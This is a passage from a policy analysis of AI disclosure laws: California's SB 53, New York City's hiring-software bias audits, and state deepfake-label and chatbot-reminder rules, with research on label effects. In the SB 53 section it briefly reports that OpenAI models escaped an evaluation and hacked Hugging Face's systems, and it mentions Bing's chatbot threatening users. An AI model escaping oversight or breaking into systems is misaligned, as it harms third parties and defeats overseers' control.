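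One test of a substantive requirement is whether a developer can fail to meet it. Under SB 53 a developer can fail in one important way, by breaking its own safety framework. The state may fine a large developer for this, so a promise that was once voluntary becomes enforceable. But the company writes the promise. Stanford Law School notes that the law does not define an adequate risk assessment, require any particular test or forbid the release of a model that does badly on the company's own tests. A company that promises to "consider" the results of its red-teaming (trying to make the model fail or cause harm) can hardly break that promise, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to prefer such wording. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

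The duty to report incidents had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 treats the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so an intrusion that harms only computers can easily fall outside that part of the definition. The reporting trigger missed this hazard even though autonomous cyberattacks are among the law's stated concerns. Near misses like this are the most useful incidents to report, because officials can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

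California's attorney general enforces the law, and injured people cannot sue under it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large and a negligible share for OpenAI or Google. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

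The size of the fine matters less if nobody can detect a violation. Under SB 53, developers must report to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the state has since passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by 2029. Lauren Edelman's work suggests this could go wrong if auditors confirm that a company has a safety process and courts treat the certificate as proof of safety. New York City's bias audits of hiring software were an early trial of mandatory outside checks.

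Employees are the other independent check, since they may know what a report omits. The final text of SB 53 mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have less protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrowing to late amendments. If lobbying explains weak rules, we would expect changes like these, although a late amendment does not by itself show who asked for it.

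Modest enforcement like SB 53's is common. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, rated 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of eight areas of risk. Only 2 percent of the 168 ratings, or about three, reached the top score, which required specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. The sample included declarations that nobody meant to enforce, so this figure exaggerates the weakness of actual laws, and only one person did the scoring. Franklin also gave Anthropic's voluntary safety policy 2.3 for keeping AI under control and the EU AI Act 1.3. Those scores lend some support to California's decision to enforce companies' policies instead of writing its own, provided the companies keep them specific.

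SB 53 seems cheap to comply with. Casper and colleagues list a set of disclosure duties and observe that the leading developers had already publicly promised to carry out even the more burdensome ones. But requiring a company to do what it already does changes little at first. The requirement's value lies in making it harder for the company to stop when competition tightens or money runs short, and nobody can measure that until a company tries to stop.

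There is little sign that SB 53 displaced a better law, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53. Legislators have also returned to the subject, though only after a hack prompted them to, whereas symbolic reassurance would predict that the law would satisfy them and keep them from returning.

### Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules

The best defense of SB 53 is that legislators did not mean it to reduce much risk by itself. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as a way to build the evidence for future regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the dilemma behind this approach, which is that a government may entrench useless rules if it acts too early but leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

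Casper and colleagues made the general argument before SB 53 existed. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Their "substantive" describes the subject of a rule, so a process rule can still be substantive in the sense used here if it lowers the risk. They argue that although ignorance about AI's dangers may be a reason to delay a ban, it is a reason to require disclosure sooner, because disclosure reduces that ignorance.

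Casper and colleagues list 15 process duties, including registration, internal and external risk assessments, documentation of security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They expect these duties to also change behavior directly. Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), internal documents about risks counted against the carmaker, and lawyers commonly advise firms to be careful about what they record. If the law requires a record that a court or the public may later read, a manager who learns of a danger has a strong reason to deal with it. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", after a phrase about the discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds.

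The argument is persuasive, but it depends on conditions that SB 53 only partly meets. Casper and colleagues rely on two of their 15 duties to keep the paperwork from becoming a formality. One gives the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version, and the other lets courts compare a company's documentation with that of its rivals. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed provided for the court comparison, not even the European Union, which fully met nine of the 15 duties. SB 53 doesn't provide for it either. Companies also choose what to reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which never published an account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

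The value of a disclosure duty as a source of evidence is roughly

*r* × *a* × *H*

where *r* is the chance that it reveals a danger officials would otherwise have missed, *a* is the chance that they then act in time, and *H* is the harm they avert. If either chance is zero the duty is symbolic, however thick the reports. For the Hugging Face break-in, the state's reading of SB 53 put *r* at zero, because OpenAI had no duty to report it under that law.

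Yet officials did act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, saying that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Newsom released recommendations that included a way to halt dangerous releases (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Bonta and a state senator then introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

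California is moving from disclosure towards rules that could stop a release, as Casper and colleagues hoped, but mainly because of an accident. This seems closer to the critics' prediction that officials respond to the last event than to a government learning from the reports it collects. SB 53 may still have helped by giving everyone a specific text to amend, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A fairer test of the evidence argument would be whether officials find a danger in the required reports and deal with it before it causes an incident.

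### How symbolic policies become real

A symbolic rule can become substantive over time. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new way of setting budgets but kept using the old one. Over the years, staff who believed in the new method gained influence, and the agency began to use it.

Employment law offers a larger body of evidence. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers that made a person or committee responsible for the result made more progress, and their other programs also worked better. Lauren Edelman had counted equal-opportunity offices among symbolic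 structures, but their staff had assigned duties and could ask difficult questions.

Outside pressure also helps make a requirement substantive. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that American companies that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law were more likely to keep the promise where regulators watched them closely.

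Judged by these findings, the most promising part of the new AI laws may be the people they put to work. New York's financial regulator has set up an office to register developers and oversee incident reports, and the state's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Officials whose careers depend on a law tend to look for ways to use it. Safety staff inside companies can cite a published framework when a manager wants to skip a test, which is another reason to regret the narrow protection for whistleblowers.

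The comparison is less encouraging about time, because the workplaces in the study by Kalev and colleagues had three decades to turn policies into practice, while AI developers release new models every few months. A requirement that takes ten years to become substantive will have been symbolic for the models released in the meantime.

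## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since examined the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's experience is relevant to AI policy because some lawmakers now want outside auditors to examine AI developers too, although the law targets discrimination rather than catastrophe and much of the software it covers is far simpler than a frontier model.

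### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion in the city until they have met several conditions. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. This can include software that ranks résumés, but not spreadsheets or spam filters. Software that searches for potential recruits also seems to fall outside the law, because the city's rules define a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific job.

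An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build or sell it, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The main statistic in the audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84. The auditor calculates the same ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two.

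Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", which is not a legal test. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.79, but there are just 17 of them, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city's rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids reading too much into small numbers, but the smallest groups often get no result.

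The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website, including the ratios and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A candidate may ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse.

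The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't penalize a bad result, so an employer can post an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it could be sued under another law.

### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The city's rules narrow "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

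An employer that bases its decisions 40 percent on a tool's score, 30 percent on experience and 30 percent on a writing test needs an audit, because the score outweighs every other criterion. A second employer that uses the same tool but gives the score and experience 35 percent each doesn't need one, even though a low score hurts an applicant almost as much.

Employers decide for themselves whether their hiring tools are covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Other employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them from the law.

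Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer claims to use it. They accept that the existing exemption may encourage employers to give software less influence. But it also means that two companies can assess the same person with the same software and only one of them has to have it audited.

### Looking for the audits

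Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to see what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, the students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

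The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that the other 95 percent or so were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have ignored the law, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer is complying. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

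The published audits had suspiciously good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that figure. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The law discourages the most useful disclosures, because an employer with a poor ratio has a financial reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. If the chance of being caught were 1 percent, the expected fine would be about $5,500. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that rejected older applicants. If posting a poor ratio made a settlement of that size 1.5 percentage points more likely, the added expected cost would equal the expected fine.

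*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger collection, which took hundreds of hours to assemble and covers the period to November 2024. It contains 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier study may come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, as in the earlier study, and the ratios were independent, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 37 percent chance of containing at least one low ratio. Employers do sometimes publish unflattering numbers, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

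### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The number may be low partly because complaints got lost. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

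The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The choice of companies is perhaps more troubling. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the department took all 32 from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not find employers that had posted nothing.

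Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors later concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the auditors are right, much of the weakness came from how the department used the law and could be fixed without a new law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

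The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The law firm expects tougher enforcement, including of rules on algorithmic decisions. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy to enforce existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More investigators could make a large difference, but only if they also check employers that have posted nothing.

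The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but leaves the audit requirement unchanged.

### What a posted audit can show

Even a perfectly enforced audit would only compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, without testing whether the people it selects can do the job. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would select each group at nearly the same rate in any large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to qualified applicants.

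Audits of scoring tools can also miss disparities because the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The posted ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

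Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, which adds more uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the city's example, the backgrounds of 250 applicants are unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 26.6 percent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. These are extreme cases, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could examine might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing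 applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

The rules allow employers that lack enough records for an audit to use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, which can reveal nothing about the tool. An employer may also rely on data pooled from many users of the same product, so a reader cannot tell how the tool treats that employer's applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law lets an employer leave out particular periods as long as it discloses the choice.

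One auditor marks tools as having "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had marked a tool as failed. But a poor impact ratio doesn't prove that an employer should drop a tool, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and nobody has to publish their ratios.

### What the law has achieved

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do some good by making employers measure what their software does. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had backed away from them even without enforcement. A purely symbolic requirement would not have changed employers' behavior in this way. Whether the change reduced discrimination depends on how those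 employers choose people now.

The law also gave auditors work and a reason to develop their methods. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms and published their data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for conducting these audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, turned the requirements into software and drew lessons for other cities and states. This work doesn't directly help applicants in New York, but a legislature that wants a better audit law can build on it.

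The law's influence on other legislatures is harder to judge. Legal Reader's *NYC's Anti-Bias AI Hiring Law Has Largely Failed So Far* (2024) reported that lawmakers elsewhere were hesitating because of New York's poor results. Connecticut has since passed a law that draws on New York's, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but the Connecticut law keeps the notices and drops the audits. When it takes effect in October 2027, courts will be able to consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, which gives employers a reason to test but doesn't make them publish the results. Lauren Edelman's research suggests this could be dangerous if judges give employers credit for testing without asking what the tests found.

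Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. New York's law leaves such effects to other statutes, which may be losing force at the federal level. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo of June 2026 arguing that enforcement based on unequal effects contradicts the main federal law on employment discrimination. If federal agencies stop bringing such cases, employers will have less to fear from posting a poor ratio and less reason to improve it.

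### A weak rule without a panic

The law has much in common with what critics described in post-9/11 security. News reports said companies now had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", though the law never required this. But the law grew out of several years of efforts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent, not out of a disaster. A council member introduced the bill in early 2020, the council passed it almost two years later, and the city took another year and a half to write the rules and put them into effect. Because the rule took this long to produce, fear of a recent event can't explain its weakness.

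The evidence for narrow drafting is better. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools. The final law covers only those that "substantially assist" a decision, and the city then defined that phrase so narrowly that an employer can avoid the law by adjusting a few weights.

Lara Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recount. They also linked lobbying to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. The rulemaking record is less one-sided, however. After hearing from employers, vendors and advocacy groups, the department revised its definition "to ensure greater focus," but in the final version it widened the range of techniques that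 count as machine learning or AI. It is unclear from the comments how much of what companies requested the city would have done anyway.

Thin enforcement is the best documented of the three explanations. It also fits Bueno de Mesquita's model of visible and hidden protection, because New Yorkers could read about a pioneering law but few would have known whether anyone was checking the audits. However, the electoral reward in the model may be missing here, since nobody has shown that hiring software affected how people in the city voted.

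The lack of complaints may be because applicants rarely know when software has rejected them. An employer that skips the audit may also skip the notice, so applicants may not know they have anything to complain about. This explanation is simpler than Murray Edelman's quiescence, in which a symbol reassures the public.

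## Labels on election deepfakes and reminders in chatbots

Two other kinds of AI disclosure rule followed widely publicized fears, unlike New York City's audit law, which took years to write and had little to do with public alarm. Most American states now regulate election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of people doing or saying things they never did, and most of those states require a label. California and New York also require some chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person. In both cases, legislators assumed that people are harder to deceive or hurt when they know they are dealing with AI.

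### Forecasts and state laws

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. *Tracker*, a list of state bills kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the usual argument for new laws, which is that a fake video might come out days or hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it.

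Only five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counts 20 more by the time Montana passed its law. In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states were considering further bills despite "little evidence" that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 29 states had such laws in effect and courts had permanently blocked two others, in California and Hawaii. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the other states require disclosure.

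In September 2024, California prohibited ads with deceptive AI content within 120 days of an election unless they were labeled "manipulated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan" and had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a parody, sued on free speech grounds. The law allowed labeled parodies, but the label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, which in his case would have filled the screen.

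A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended the law within weeks. EPIC, a privacy group, defended it in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), but Mendez struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to do so and that it censored and compelled speech, as Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports.

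The same month, Mendez struck down a related law that would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them. California has appealed. HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers, says that part of the dispute is whether the California law is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The rulings did not affect a narrower California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their own ads.

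### What deepfakes did in 2024

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, checked the forecasts for 2024 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

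Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-made fakes. One cheap fake in India reversed a politician's prediction by cutting out the word "not".

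Cost does matter to someone who wants to make thousands of fakes. The magician who made the Biden recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making false content was never the hard part, because someone still has to get it in front of people, and those most likely to believe it already agree with it.

Their database contains only what journalists noticed, so it would miss a fake that nobody exposed. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries. Counting cases also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Michigan Public (2024) recounts that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to make a video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Few viewers can have thought he was alive, but the video may still have won votes. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher who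 thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

Perhaps deepfakes did little harm because people had prepared for them. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Nobody repeated the stunt on that scale. There is also some evidence in *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which found that influencers and consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

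I find this only partly convincing as a defense of the new state laws. The rules that the commission enforced against the robocall were years old and applied whether or not AI was used. If the new laws had been preventing a lot of deception, we would expect people to have switched to cheap fakes, which laws written for AI often don't cover. Cheap fakes were common, but they were also common before the laws. Comparing states with and without the laws would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

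### The 2026 midterms

Two years later campaigns were using AI heavily. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the total at more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90 percent of the ads. These counts are probably low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) calls its own list an undercount, and the project's researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers and news reports, which tends to miss the ads whose makers hid the AI best.

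Many of the ads used humor or exaggeration, according to *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026). In one, Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor of California, appeared as a gladiator. Others were closer to what people had feared in 2024. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad by Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas that showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon.

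Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. Most of these unlabeled videos may have been legal. For example, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran unlabeled deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments, and Georgia law did not require a label.

In Michigan, by contrast, a group disclosed in writing and speech that it had used AI in an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. The ad showed him in a fabricated family photo and playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Viewers could learn from the label how the group had made the pictures, but the ad still made its accusation. A disclosure law that permits this ad is symbolic unless the label makes viewers discount what they see.

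Nobody yet knows whether these ads changed votes. Hilton's loss doesn't settle the question, because many candidates who run ordinary ads also lose. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* explains that researchers have lost much of their access to data on what people see on social media, so they may never find a good answer.

### Whether the alarm was a moral panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic fit election deepfakes unevenly. The headlines and the number of new laws show that concern was high. Hostility is harder to find. Officials pursued the consultant behind the Biden call, but most of the alarm was about a technology, and no group of people became a folk devil. Politicians showed considerable consensus, and according to Public Citizen, the laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. But researchers disagreed, and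 Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that there would be no misinformation apocalypse.

The alarm was out of proportion to what happened in 2024, if the forecasts are taken at face value. That judgment is less certain for 2026. The last criterion for a moral panic, volatility, is missing because the concern has lasted for years. OpenAI cited the risk of misinformation when it held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, the same worry returned with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, and states were still passing laws in 2026. An even older example is a 1912 bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to retouch photographs without the subject's consent. So "moral panic" seems to me the wrong term for what was mostly a bad forecast.

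Garland's additional test is whether people treat the offense as a symptom of a wider malaise. Kapoor and Narayanan describe nearly the opposite. They think the alarm about AI was comforting because it turned the decline of journalism and trust into a discrete technical problem that someone could fix.

Others apply the term to fear of AI in general. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) describes a cycle of marvel, anxiety and legislation that goes back to the elevator. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show whether a new alarm is false. Andreessen's list of technologies that caused panics includes the car, yet road crashes kill more than a million people a year. The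 record of 2024 can't settle the argument about AI catastrophes either, because it concerns a frequent and fairly visible harm, so forecasts about it can soon be checked.

### What labels do to viewers

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as video, audio or text to test whether deepfake video deceives more people than the other two formats. The video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that viewers rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The two results are compatible, because a good deepfake can pass for a real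 recording and still deceive no more people than a made-up article.

Telling people that something is AI-made often has little effect on whether it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95 percent of the participants who saw one believed it. However, the arguments were honest, and the quality of an honest argument need not depend on who wrote it.

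A fabricated confession is different because it is worthless as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), describes three experiments with fewer than 700 people in all. Participants watched a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing, and many relied on it when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that they said they believed.

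Labels can also lower trust in content that is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that a political consultants' foundation found a similar pattern with real and fake videos, where a disclaimer made voters more distrustful of the content. If half of the AI content in an election is harmless, as in Kapoor and Narayanan's sample, labeling all of it would cast doubt on as many harmless items as deceptive ones.

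The effect of labels on unlabeled fakes may matter more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested warnings that a headline was false. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When only some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 percent of those but 36.2 percent of the others, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked.

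These numbers give a rough idea of how widely labels must be used before they help. If a share *x* of false items carries a warning, the average rate of sharing is

16.1*x* + 36.2(1 − *x*)

which is below 29.8 only if *x* is greater than about 0.32. In the midterms, fewer than 30 percent of AI campaign videos had a disclaimer. The comparison is loose, since an AI label is weaker than a warning of falsehood, and the boost to unlabeled items probably shrinks when labels are rare. But it suggests that a patchwork of state laws could do slightly more harm than good, even if every campaign obeys the law of its own state.

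Labels on political ads may mainly penalize candidates for using AI. The researcher Scott Babwah Brennen told Marketplace that when ads carried the labels, people thought less of candidates from their own party or with no party affiliation, although the effects were small and many viewers did not notice the labels. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) also reports that respondents were least supportive of labeling only deceptive uses, the approach most states had chosen. The penalty to candidates might discourage campaigns from using AI, but where labels are optional, it discourages them from disclosing that they used it.

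### Europe's labeling rule

The European Union's rules are broader. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-made images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose it, with a lighter duty for satire and art. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year gave companies with generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

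Machine-readable marks could make labeling less patchy, because platforms could detect them and add visible labels automatically. Without these marks, detection is poor. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves.

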